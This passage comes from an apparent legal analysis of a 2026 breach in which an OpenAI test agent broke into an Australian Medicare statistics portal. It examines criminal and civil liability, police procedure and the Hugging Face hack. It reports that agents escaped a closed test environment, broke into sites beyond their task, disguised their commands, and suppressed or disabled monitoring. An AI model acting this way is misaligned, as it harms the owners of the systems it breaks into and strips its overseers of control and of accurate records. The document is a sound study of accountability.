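OpenAI had some warning before the Medicare breach, since staff had seen agents in a hacking test reach the internet in May. But those agents had escaped from a closed environment, while the Medicare agent was supposed to be online. The May incident might show that staff knew models could ignore limits, which would support a finding of recklessness about some kinds of misbehaviour, but it is far from proof that anyone knew an agent would break into a statistics site.

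A blog post about the July breach, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, asks whether OpenAI was criminally reckless because it had co-authored a paper predicting such behaviour. Publishing a prediction is good evidence that the publisher knew of the risk. But in Australia, proving recklessness about unauthorised access would not satisfy section 478.1.

Whatever OpenAI expected before the July breach, it could hardly claim to be surprised by another one later in 2026. By then it knew about Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and many other cases. Toner (2026), who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, argued in *Helen Toner: the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the July breach was itself predictable.

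This would make recklessness and negligence much easier to prove, and the number of runs might even help prove knowledge. If one run in ten million ends in a break-in, a company that launches 100 million similar runs should expect about ten break-ins, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. A prosecutor could argue that the company was aware that unauthorised access would happen "in the ordinary course of events", which is enough for both intention and knowledge under the Code.

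The argument is clever but probably too broad. Car makers know that some of their cars will kill people, yet nobody concludes that they intend those deaths. Section 478.1 also concerns a particular act of access, while a company may be sure that an agent will break in somewhere without knowing where or when. The prosecutor would do better with a narrower case, such as one against a developer that knew a specific model was breaking into a specific kind of site and ran the same test again unchanged.

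Earlier incidents could also strengthen the argument about corporate culture. A company that keeps running agents in the same way after dozens of break-ins looks as though it tolerates them. But new controls would count in its favour, and OpenAI described such controls to Parliament in October. A later case would depend more on how well those controls worked and whether staff followed them than on anything OpenAI knew in June.

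### The same facts under American and British law

The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom have all joined, explains some of the similarity between countries. It requires members to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right". This is a minimum, so the convention doesn't prevent members from creating a wider offence.

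The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on criminal and civil responsibility for AI systems, quotes this wording from the Act. The Act can cover foreign computers that affect American commerce or communications, which might include the Medicare portal. Some of its other offences require only recklessness about damage, but the offender must still have accessed the computer intentionally.

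Companies are easier to convict in the United States than in Australia. A federal court can generally hold a company responsible for a crime that an ordinary employee commits at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors don't need to prove that senior managers were involved or that the company had a bad culture. But an employee must have had the required intention, and in the Medicare case none seems to have had it.

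An American case shows why that intention matters. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers. It spread much faster than he expected and disabled machines across the early internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended to enter the computers without authority, and prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended the damage. A developer who sends out an agent to break into websites could expect similar treatment if the agent causes more damage than intended, but OpenAI sent its agent to look up a number.

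Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 would probably lead to the same result if the portal had been British. Its basic offence covers anyone who makes a computer do something with intent to gain unauthorised access. The intent need not concern any particular computer or data, so a prosecutor could avoid some of the argument about which website a developer had in mind. But the person must know that the access is unauthorised when they set the computer to work, and OpenAI's staff apparently expected the agent to use public sources when they started it.

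British prosecutors have also traditionally found it hard to attribute a guilty mind to a large company, because they had to prove that one of the few people who controlled the business had one. Parliament began widening this rule to senior managers in 2023. The wider rule would make no difference without evidence that a senior manager knew of the break-in.

### Whether the law has a gap

Walsh thinks Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company", whose cybersecurity he called "woeful". Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch has also called for existing hacking laws to be enforced. Their argument has some merit, since a company should not escape the law merely because its software acted rather than its staff. But Walsh criticises the company for carelessness, which is not an offence under section 478.1.

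Recent papers mostly find that criminal law is poorly suited to AI agents. *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025), which compares India, the United States and the European Union, argues that fraud laws require deliberate deception and that an AI system has no subjective intent to attribute to a company. The paper is about false environmental claims, but its reasoning also applies to computer offences. *Operational Agency* finds a wider mismatch, in both criminal and civil law, and proposes a legal fiction for tracing responsibility in AI systems.

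The same paper describes how a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber and charged the safety driver instead. The paper warns that blame can fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had. The Medicare breach presents the opposite problem, because nobody had a role like the safety driver's. The nearest human might be an engineer who had started a large batch of tests and never heard of the portal.

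*The AI Criminal Mastermind* treats a user who tells an agent to commit a crime as liable in the ordinary way, since the user supplies both the act and the intention. So these papers don't show that present law fails whenever a crime involves an AI agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also mentions criminal negligence as a possible basis for liability in some cases. Negligence may be enough for offences such as manslaughter, but not for unauthorised access in Australia.

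There is a respectable argument for leaving the law as it is. Computer-crime law has never punished purely accidental access. If a university's badly written program accessed a restricted database by accident, few people would want the programmer prosecuted, and the database's owner might have a civil claim instead. Requiring intention and knowledge protects people who make honest mistakes, including security researchers who sometimes go further than they meant to when testing systems.

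The comparison is less convincing when a company runs agents on an enormous scale, knows that some will break into other people's systems and can pay for better safeguards. *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026) quotes Avinash Singh, a lawyer at Astor Legal, as saying that no offence covers harm from AI "without human intent or negligence". The gap is wider for computer access, because even a grossly negligent developer would commit no offence under section 478.1. The government's proposed failure-to-prevent offence is meant to deal with such cases, but it would not normally apply to a breach that happened before Parliament created it.

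## What police and prosecutors can do

By early November 2026 the Australian Federal Police (AFP) had not opened a criminal investigation into the Medicare breach and had received no formal report of a crime. Police had therefore not looked for internal OpenAI messages that might show whether anyone knew in June what the agent was doing. A prosecution would depend largely on such evidence, almost all of which is in the United States.

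### Reporting a breach to the police

Normally the affected agency reports a federal crime, the AFP decides whether to investigate, and the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions (CDPP) decides whether to lay charges. According to the AFP's *Investigative services for government bodies*, the agency fills in a form in which it describes the alleged conduct and the harm, lists its evidence, and explains what action it could take itself and how it could help the police. In urgent cases, the agency can phone first and send the form within 24 hours. The AFP may then consult the CDPP about whether an offence has probably occurred.

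The AFP wants agencies to contact it before investigating a suspected federal crime themselves. Services Australia called in the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) on 15 September, but Information Age's timeline, based on the tabled documents, shows no contact with the police between 10 and 19 September. That is understandable for the first few days, when staff thought they might have an ordinary bug report. But by 18 September they were briefing their minister on a breach by another organisation's agent, and they could easily have called the AFP.

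An agency that has asked for the AFP's help must also consult it before commenting in public. Anthony Albanese announced the breach and the possibility of a police referral at the same press conference. In most hacking cases, such an announcement could prompt a suspect to destroy evidence. The announcement mattered less here because OpenAI had reported the breach itself and already knew the government was looking into it.

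Members of the public can also report crimes to the Australian Federal Police, so the experts who wanted OpenAI prosecuted did not have to wait for the government to do so. But they could have offered little evidence beyond news reports, because Services Australia held the server logs.

### How the AFP chooses its cases

The AFP cannot investigate everything, so it ranks each federal crime from 1, the most serious, to 5. According to its *Operational priorities*, the ranking combines a five-level score for the crime's potential harm with another for how far police action could reduce that harm.

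The Medicare breach would probably have been a low priority for the AFP. The agent is not known to have taken personal data, the portal was offline before ministers heard about the breach, and OpenAI was already searching for similar incidents. But the AFP also considers potential harm, and an agent that breaks into a statistics site could presumably break into something more important. Police action might also have made other developers more careful. Even so, the AFP has to weigh such a case against crimes with identifiable victims and suspects who are still active.

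The AFP would probably have treated an investigation as "sensitive". AFP (2023) defines sensitive investigations as those that involve matters such as Australia's international relationships, the running of government or a prominent organisation, and that are also of significant public interest. The Medicare breach arguably met all of these conditions. Cyprus Mail noted that Washington had already criticised Australia over its regulation of American technology companies. Senior officers tend to supervise sensitive investigations more closely.

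### The prosecutor's decision

If the AFP had investigated and sent the CDPP a brief of evidence, prosecutors would have applied two tests from the CDPP's *Prosecution Policy*. They need some evidence for every element of the offence and a reasonable prospect of conviction. If they have both, they consider whether a prosecution is in the public interest. (A speech by the CDPP (2025) describes a three-stage test, with the public interest as the third stage, apparently because it counts the two evidence requirements separately.)

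The known evidence is probably too weak to support a prosecution. OpenAI's email to Services Australia would help prove what the agent did, but it contains no evidence that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Prosecutors also have to consider whether a court would admit each piece of evidence.

The public-interest test is more evenly balanced. The table applies the most relevant factors in the policy.

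| Factor | The Medicare breach | Does it favour prosecution? |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | An intrusion into a government server, with no known loss of personal data | Mostly no |
| Mitigating and aggravating circumstances | OpenAI reported the breach, apologised and offered evidence, but only after a delay of 29 days | Partly |
| How common the offence is, and the need to deter it | OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents | Yes |
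| Alternatives to prosecution | Australia had no AI regulator that could impose a fine | Yes |
| The victim's attitude | Albanese called the breach unacceptable and, days later, called OpenAI "constructive and open" | Unclear |
| The likely result of a conviction | A fine of at most about A$200,000 | No |

A prosecutor could reasonably decide either way on these factors. The strongest reason to charge OpenAI is that it would otherwise face no legal consequence in Australia. The small fine is a reason not to charge, but a conviction would also show other developers that the offence applies to them.

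The policy forbids prosecutors from considering any political advantage or disadvantage to the government. That rule would have mattered here because the government wants AI companies to train models in Australia, partly to gain "access and influence" with them, according to Information Age. A decision not to charge OpenAI could easily look like a favour, though no public evidence suggests that it was one.

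### Credit for self-reporting

Australian police and prosecutors have for years encouraged companies to report their own crimes, mainly in cases of foreign bribery. The Australian Federal Police (AFP, 2023) told companies that their level of cooperation would be one of the key public-interest factors for the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions. *Should you self-report?* (Doogue, 2026) explains that under a newer AFP guideline, dated April 2026, a company that genuinely cooperates may get a civil resolution with no conviction, though at a high price.

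The guideline is mainly about bribery, but the AFP may apply its principles to other crimes, according to Bright Law's *AFP Corporate Investigation guidelines*. Mondaq's *AFP guidance on self reporting and cooperation in foreign bribery* adds that a court must approve any final orders and the AFP judges the quality and timeliness of a company's report.

OpenAI would deserve some credit under these rules, because it revealed a breach that Services Australia had missed and offered more evidence. Its delay and the wording of its email would count against it, and it wrote to the agency rather than the police. To get full credit, a company would also have to give investigators its internal records and make staff available.

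Police and prosecutors have good reason to reward even an imperfect report. If OpenAI had faced charges because it sent the email, another developer with a similar breach in its logs might keep quiet. This justifies a lighter outcome for a company that comes forward, but police should still examine the facts. The AFP's guideline assumes that they investigate before settling the case.

### The outcome for OpenAI

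Albanese had wanted the taskforce's advice on whether to refer the matter to police. The public learned the outcome only from the AFP's reply to Kate Chaney, in which the AFP said it saw "no identified need for further law enforcement action at this stage".

Nobody had made a formal referral by early November, and it is not public whether anyone formally decided against one, or who did. As the victim, Services Australia could have reported the breach, and the taskforce could have advised ministers to ask for a referral, but the government has withheld the review's full report.

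The legal ground is not public either. The AFP's wording could mean that it saw no offence, thought the breach too minor, or was waiting for the review. At the press conference on 10 November, a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, but Albanese did not answer directly.

The best clue may be a remark in Information Age by Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs, that there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". He seems to have been thinking of the need to prove knowledge, the main weakness in a case against OpenAI. But he was arguing for new law, and he did not say that this problem had decided the Medicare case.

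Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reported in November that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The site compiled the story from other reports with the help of AI, and it did not name anyone who had ruled out charges. The AFP's statement is much better evidence, and its words "at this stage" allow for a later investigation. A company can also be charged at any time with an offence that carries a penalty this large.

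The AFP has explained itself more fully in another politically sensitive case. In July 2023 it received allegations that a witness had lied to the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. A board chaired by a deputy commissioner oversaw the investigation. The AFP announced in its *Update on Robodebt allegations* that it had not found enough admissible evidence that the witness intended to mislead the commission. Intention was the difficulty in that case too, but the police examined the documents before reaching that conclusion.

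### Containing an intrusion and building a case

ASD's early involvement was not a police investigation. Its specialists help the victim find out how an intruder got in, remove any remaining access and check other systems. They need answers quickly and can often act on a probable one.

Police have to prove what happened beyond reasonable doubt. They need original records, a documented history of who handled them, and witnesses who can explain them in court. Staff who urgently rebuild a server may overwrite files needed as evidence. An intelligence agency may be reluctant to disclose its methods to a defendant's lawyers, and limited-use protection can restrict what authorities do with information a company volunteered.

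The two kinds of work can be done together. When criminals stole 9.7 million records from the health insurer Medibank in 2022, the Australian Federal Police (AFP) and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) began investigating immediately. Kershaw, then the AFP's commissioner, described in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* how officers from both agencies worked with Medibank to collect evidence. Soon after the attack, he had announced that police believed the culprits were in Russia.

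Identifying the intruder is often the hardest part of a hacking case, but in the Medicare case OpenAI identified itself by email. Police would instead have had to establish what OpenAI's staff knew and intended, and ASD's technical work on the server could provide very little evidence of that.

### Getting evidence from the United States

Australian police could easily get the portal's logs from Services Australia. They could also search OpenAI's Australian office with a warrant, although its staff there probably had nothing to do with running the model. They might have asked OpenAI's Jason Kwon for a voluntary interview when he flew to Sydney in October, but he could have refused. They would need OpenAI's consent or American help to get the agent's transcript and the staff's messages from June.

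The quickest tool is the data-access agreement between Australia and the United States, which took effect in January 2024. It lets Australian authorities send orders to American communications and cloud companies without asking the American government to obtain the data. If an Australian used a chatbot to plan a serious crime, police could use the agreement to request the conversation.

The agreement would probably be useless in the Medicare case. It covers crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and unauthorised access to restricted data carries a maximum of two years. It is also designed for data that a company holds for its users, such as emails and stored files, whereas OpenAI's training logs are its own records. And Australia may not use it to target American citizens or companies.

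Mutual legal assistance is slower but much better suited to the job. The Attorney-General's Department sends a request to the US Justice Department, which can ask an American court to order a company to produce documents. American authorities can also carry out searches and question witnesses. Australia could ask for the agent's full transcript, the instructions it received, the safeguards in force and any messages about the run. OpenAI could not refuse on the ground that the documents might incriminate it, because companies have no privilege against self-incrimination under American law. Its employees, however, have a right to silence.

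A treaty request can take many months, and the United States may refuse one that would harm its essential interests. American officials already treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, so they might hand over logs but refuse access to an unreleased model. Australia must also base its request on a criminal matter, so ministers cannot use the treaty to find out more unless the AFP is investigating.

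Extradition brings a suspect to court but does not produce evidence. The treaty between Australia and the United States requires an offence punishable by more than a year in prison in both countries. The Australian offence meets that condition, but the basic American offence of obtaining information without authorisation carries at most one year unless there is an aggravating factor, such as commercial gain. More importantly, nobody has publicly identified an employee who could be charged. A company can't be extradited, but an Australian court could summon OpenAI, which would have commercial reasons to appear.

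### Checking OpenAI's account

Police would start by comparing the portal's logs with OpenAI's email, as Services Australia did, but they would need the company's original records as well as its summary.

They would first make exact copies and calculate a digital fingerprint for each file, so that any later change would show. Then they would match every command in the agent's transcript to a request in the server's log. If a command had no matching request, the server's log might be incomplete. Requests with no matching command would be more worrying, because they could come from another agent, a human intruder, or activity that OpenAI had missed or left out.

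A victim's server logs are good evidence of what an AI agent did but much weaker evidence of why. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company identified the two flaws that the agents used and concluded that the agents had opened five customer datasets. It also inferred that they were looking for solutions to the test, but the independent investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, later came to a different view.

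Criminal liability depends on what people intended and knew, so an agent's motive would not settle the case. Investigators would need to find out who started the run, what alerts it set off and whether anyone read them. They would look for staff messages about similar agents and interview the engineers. Running the model again might show how often it breaks into websites, but it could not prove what happened on 19 June, because models can respond differently to the same task.

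OpenAI's own records may have gaps as well. In July some agents disguised commands they had run. According to California's lawsuit, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Police would therefore want network records and other logs that the agent could not alter.

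The volume of data is another obstacle. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon told the committee OpenAI is checking its tests back to November 2025. Information Age reported that the company is using its own AI models and about 7,000 specialised chips for the work. A small police team could probably verify one known break-in, but police could not realistically repeat the whole search to confirm that OpenAI had found every Australian case.

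California's experience suggests that companies disclose more when they are legally compelled to answer. The state's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint he filed the next month alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested this claim, and OpenAI may still have been preparing some of the other incidents for publication. Even so, the gap is a good reason for police not to rely on a company's public list.

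### The FBI and American prosecutors

OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face breach only well after someone had alerted the FBI, according to *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026), a Reuters story published by Business Standard. Hugging Face, which did not yet know who was responsible, presumably alerted the bureau.

OpenAI said in July that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities (Business Standard, *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*). Its August reply to Representative Greg Casar did not mention any such contact. The FBI declined to comment (Combs 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). There is no public sign that the FBI or the Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, though either could be conducting one in private.

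An FBI investigation could help Australia because investigators could obtain OpenAI's records under American law and share the relevant ones. But a case file about Hugging Face might not contain anything about the Medicare agent, which was doing a different task.

State authorities have acted more openly. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced an investigation of OpenAI on 24 August and issued a subpoena, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. He is examining whether the company broke the state's consumer-protection law. California's lawsuit, also a civil case, cites the Australian websites among the systems OpenAI's agents accessed. As far as is publicly known, no country's police have charged OpenAI or any of its staff over the 2026 breaches.

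## Civil claims against the developer

Services Australia could sue OpenAI without waiting for the police. It would have to show only that each part of its claim was more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. A court could also order OpenAI to hand over relevant internal records. If the agency won, it could probably enforce the judgment in California, whose courts recognise most foreign awards of compensation but not foreign fines.

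As far as anyone knows, the agent destroyed nothing and took no personal data, so the agency's main loss was the money it spent responding. That loss is difficult to claim for because courts developed most civil claims to deal with injuries, damaged property and broken agreements. On the known facts, the agency could at best hope to recover the cost of its investigation.

### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty by failing to take reasonable precautions, and that the breach caused a loss.

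Australian courts readily find a duty of care where carelessness could injure someone or damage their property. They are much more cautious about pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. This is partly because one mistake can cause such loss to a great many people. If an agent took a popular payment site offline, for example, thousands of shops might lose a day's sales.

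The High Court has allowed some of these claims. In a 1976 case, a dredge broke an oil pipeline that Caltex used but did not own, and Caltex recovered the extra cost of moving its oil another way. In 1999 the court sided with potato growers who lost access to the Western Australian market because a company had supplied diseased seed to a nearby farm. The company knew such growers could suffer, and the growers could do nothing to protect themselves.

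Services Australia could reasonably argue that it resembles Caltex, since it was a single, identifiable victim. But it is less like the potato growers, because an agency can patch or retire its own website. It could also argue that the agent's test file damaged the server, which would avoid the problem of pure economic loss, but a small file that did no apparent harm is weak evidence of damage.

An Australian court might also decide that the carelessness happened in California and apply Californian law. That would not help claimants much, because in 2019 California's Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that lost income but suffered no property damage after a gas leak near Los Angeles.

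A breach of duty would be easier to prove. A court would weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the burden of preventing it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* acknowledges that harm from an autonomous agent may be hard to foresee, but warns against accepting that developers can predict a model's benefits but not its harms. The agency would need to show only that OpenAI could have foreseen this general kind of harm. OpenAI's staff had already seen agents get around their limits during a hacking test in May.

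In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, the lawyer Everett Lupton suggested precautions including limited access, detailed logs, human approval for sensitive actions and automatic shutdown when something unusual happens. It is much more reasonable to expect a developer to stop an agent that starts sending commands to a stranger's server than to require approval for every web request, which would be impractical across billions of runs. OpenAI has admitted that this model ran without its full set of safeguards.

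To prove causation, the agency would have to show that a reasonable safeguard would probably have prevented the break-in. Developers can sometimes also argue that a user who deliberately defeated a model's safeguards was the real cause of the harm. OpenAI could not argue this here because it set the task itself.

OpenAI could, however, blame the agency for keeping an old and vulnerable portal online. Courts in Australia and California can reduce a claimant's damages to reflect its share of the fault, but in many other American states a claimant who is mostly at fault gets nothing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault when AI causes harm, cites earlier research by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to assign victims more than half the fault where doing so would end the claim.

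### Trespass to goods

Trespass to goods is direct interference with an object in someone else's possession, such as a server. The claimant does not have to show a duty of care, so the claim avoids the hardest part of a negligence case. Running commands on a server changes the contents of its memory, which is arguably physical interference.

It's unclear whether harmless interference is enough to support a claim in Australia, but California law requires harm. Intel sued a former employee who had sent critical emails to thousands of its staff, and lost in the state's Supreme Court in 2003 because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. The time employees spent reading and blocking the emails did not count as harm to the computers. OpenAI could make the same argument about the Medicare portal, which kept working until the agency switched it off.

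### Breach of a site's terms of use

A contract claim would suit the agency's losses much better. Courts routinely compensate claimants for financial loss when someone breaks an agreement, and the claimant usually doesn't have to prove carelessness.

A claim for breach of contract requires an agreement. Courts generally hold visitors to a website's terms if they clicked to accept them or knew about them, but a link at the bottom of a page is often not enough. An AI agent could probably accept terms on its operator's behalf, because Australia's electronic transactions law recognises contracts made by automated systems without a person checking each one. An agent that only opens a public page and requests a table has not clearly accepted anything. The agent must also have broken one of the agency's terms.

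In 2004 an American appeals court enforced a website's terms against Verio, whose software queried the site every day, because Verio knew the terms and kept using the service. The case suggests that an agency could write to the main developers before the next breach and set out what their agents may do on its sites. A developer whose agents then kept using those sites would find it harder to deny that it had accepted the terms.

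### Privacy law

People whose records an agent reads have a different set of claims. Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue for a serious invasion of privacy, which includes misuse of their personal information. They don't have to show financial loss, but they must prove that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly, so a developer who was only careless would not be liable. Recklessness is easier to prove than the knowledge required for the restricted-data offence.

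People whose records were exposed could also complain about the developer to Australia's privacy commissioner, who can order compensation. The Privacy Act requires organisations to collect personal information by lawful and fair means, and it covers foreign companies that do business in Australia. The same people could complain about the agency if its poor security had exposed their records.

Services Australia could not use these claims to recover its own costs, because only individuals can bring them. OpenAI says the agent reached no personal information, and if that is correct, no patient has a claim either.

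### The civil action under American computer-crime law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows victims of computer crimes to sue. Under the version of the U.S. Code in force in November 2026, they in most cases need losses of at least US$5,000 within a year. Alternatives to this threshold include physical injury, a threat to public health and interference with someone's medical care, but a breach of a statistics portal would not meet any of them.

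The threshold is easy to meet because the Act defines loss broadly, including the reasonable cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system to its earlier condition. Lost revenue also counts if the breach interrupted a service. Foreign governments can also sue if the computer is connected closely enough to American commerce or communications. A claimant must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

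The Act would therefore cover much of what an agency spends after a breach, but the agency would still have to prove a violation, which means showing that OpenAI's staff intended the unauthorised access. The civil standard of proof is lower than the criminal one, but intent is still required. A claimant also can't sue under the Act on the grounds that OpenAI designed the model badly, because Congress ruled out claims for negligent software design.

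California's own computer-crime law has no US$5,000 minimum. The owner of a computer can recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, and such checking was most of what Services Australia had to do. But the owner must prove that the defendant acted "knowingly".

A newer Californian law, AB 316, has applied since January 2026. It prevents a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI could not escape liability by blaming the agent, but the claimant would still have to prove knowledge, and OpenAI could still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

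### Why product liability fits badly

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces the modern American version to the mid-twentieth century, when courts responded to the difficulty of proving that manufacturers had been negligent. Victims of AI agents have a similar difficulty, which is an argument for applying the same rule to AI developers. The rule may not cover the Medicare portal breach, however, because OpenAI had not sold or supplied the model that broke in.

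The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Placing a product on the market means first supplying it there in the course of business, even for free. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

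The phrase "puts into service" might apply to some unreleased models, because it covers a product's first use in the EU in the course of business when nobody has supplied it there before. It could apply to a developer that ran an internal model on servers in Ireland, although no court has yet decided this. A developer that ran the model only in California would have a good argument that the phrase did not apply.

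Even then, a public agency could not claim under the directive, which compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of data they do not use for work. It does not cover pure economic loss or privacy violations on their own. Australia's product liability rules similarly require someone to have supplied the goods, and mostly protect people and their private property.

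### A worked example

Suppose an agency spends A$1 million after a breach like the Medicare one. It pays A$300,000 for forensic work to find out what the agent did, A$100,000 to patch the portal's code and A$600,000 to move the data to a newer site. These figures are hypothetical, not an estimate of what Services Australia spent. The agent took no personal data.

| Route | Forensics: A$300,000 | Patching: A$100,000 | Moving the portal: A$600,000 |
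|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Possibly, if the court allows a claim for pure economic loss | Probably not | Probably not |
| Trespass to goods | Doubtful in Australia; no in California | No | No |
| Terms of use | Yes, if OpenAI had accepted terms that the agent broke | Probably not | Probably not |
| Privacy law | No | No | No |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Yes, if staff intended the unauthorised access | Only work that restores the system | Probably not |
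| Product liability | No | No | No |

The agency has a weak claim for the cost of patching and moving the portal because the vulnerability existed before the breach. It would have had to patch or replace the portal eventually, and compensation is meant to restore a victim to its earlier position, not leave it better off. The agency might recover some of the extra cost of doing the work urgently.

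If the agency won its negligence claim but the court found it 30 per cent responsible for the loss because it had kept an outdated portal online, the A$300,000 would fall to A$210,000. Legal fees could easily exceed that. A large leak of patient records would be very different, because thousands of people might have their own claims.

### Lawsuits over the 2026 breaches

No Australian agency is publicly known to have sued OpenAI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an American non-profit, filed the first case over the breaches, suing OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September over the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without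 merit".

LASST did not own any of the computers involved, and Hugging Face is not a party. The group therefore relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. To sue under that law, LASST had to show that it had lost money or property itself, and it claimed as its loss the resources it had diverted to educating regulators and the public about the breach, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which gives the claim some support. LASST is seeking a court order against unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents, but not damages.

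*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST also alleges OpenAI employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", meaning that they deliberately avoided finding out. This is more plausible for Hugging Face than for the Medicare portal, because OpenAI staff had watched agents take over an internal server days before the Hugging Face hack and then resumed the hacking tests. The complaint also lists the Australian websites, but mainly as evidence that the agents will probably break out again.

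Four other non-profits went much further on 12 November, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Medicare breach, a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university library. The non-profits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A judge could accept all their allegations about the breaches and still refuse to issue an order that would halt much of the industry.

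American states have also sued, but to enforce the law, not to recover the cost of repairing their own computers. California's case concerns the breaches, but the Florida Attorney General's June complaint concerns ChatGPT's effects on users and relies on the state's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. Eight more states sued in October over harm to ChatGPT users and are seeking financial penalties.

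### Negligence or strict liability

Legal scholars disagree about whether a victim should have to prove that an AI developer was careless. The alternative is strict liability, which makes the developer pay for the harm its system causes even if the developer was careful.

Supporters of strict liability argue that fault is hard to trace when an AI system causes harm. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an AI system causes harm that nobody programmed or intended, and the system itself cannot be held responsible. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), Vladeck argued in 2014 that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate such losses. Strict liability would also give developers a reason to run fewer risky tests, whereas negligence liability mainly gives them a reason to run each test carefully.

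The economist John Quiggin makes a related argument about the Medicare breach in *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’* (Crooked Timber, 2026). He thinks either the person who wrote the prompt or the company that made the model should pay. If nobody can tell which was at fault, he would make each liable for the full amount and let them divide the cost. In the Medicare case, OpenAI both wrote the prompt and made the model, so the cost would not need to be divided.

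Quiggin also considers it naive to rely on guardrails, because agents will treat them as more obstacles to get around. If he is right, courts deciding negligence claims would have to either find it careless to run such agents on the internet at all, or accept that a developer that installs every reasonable guardrail owes nothing when they fail, leaving the victim to bear the loss.

Defenders of a negligence standard reply that strict liability penalises careful developers along with careless ones and may discourage useful work. *Law Proofing the Future* considers strict liability a viable option for AI, but acknowledges that tort law has not adopted it in most contexts. It also quotes an observation that people made identical arguments in Roman times.

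*Acting with AI* takes a middle position, in which courts would decide responsibility by examining how a person and an AI system divided the planning. Strict liability would suit simple tools with defects and cases where evidence of that interaction is missing. The weakness of this approach is that developers hold most of the evidence, and a court can order them to produce it only after the victim has started an expensive lawsuit.

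Another compromise is to reserve strict liability for the worst accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours liability that is "strict, limited, and exclusive" for a narrow set of catastrophes. Many countries have similar rules for nuclear accidents, under which the operator alone pays, up to a cap, without proof of fault. The paper's proposal would not have covered an incident as small as the Medicare breach.

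Strict liability seems the fairer rule for a developer that tests unreleased models on the open internet. The developer chooses how many agents to run and keeps the records, while the owner of a breached website gets nothing from the test. But removing the need to prove fault would not help Services Australia unless a legislature also allowed claims for the cost of investigating a breach that damaged nothing.

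## The rapid review and the proposed AI regulator, November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government released 18 recommendations from its rapid review of the Medicare breach. On the same day it announced that it would legislate safety duties for frontier AI companies and create a regulator to enforce them. The reviewers mostly told departments to "consider" or "explore" new rules for AI companies. Ministers made the firm promises when they announced the planned law, and the government will not introduce a bill to Parliament until 2027. Many news reports conflated the review with the announcement.

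The reviewers went further on the government's own security, but much of what they recommended there repeats advice that Services Australia had received before the breach.

### How the government ran the review

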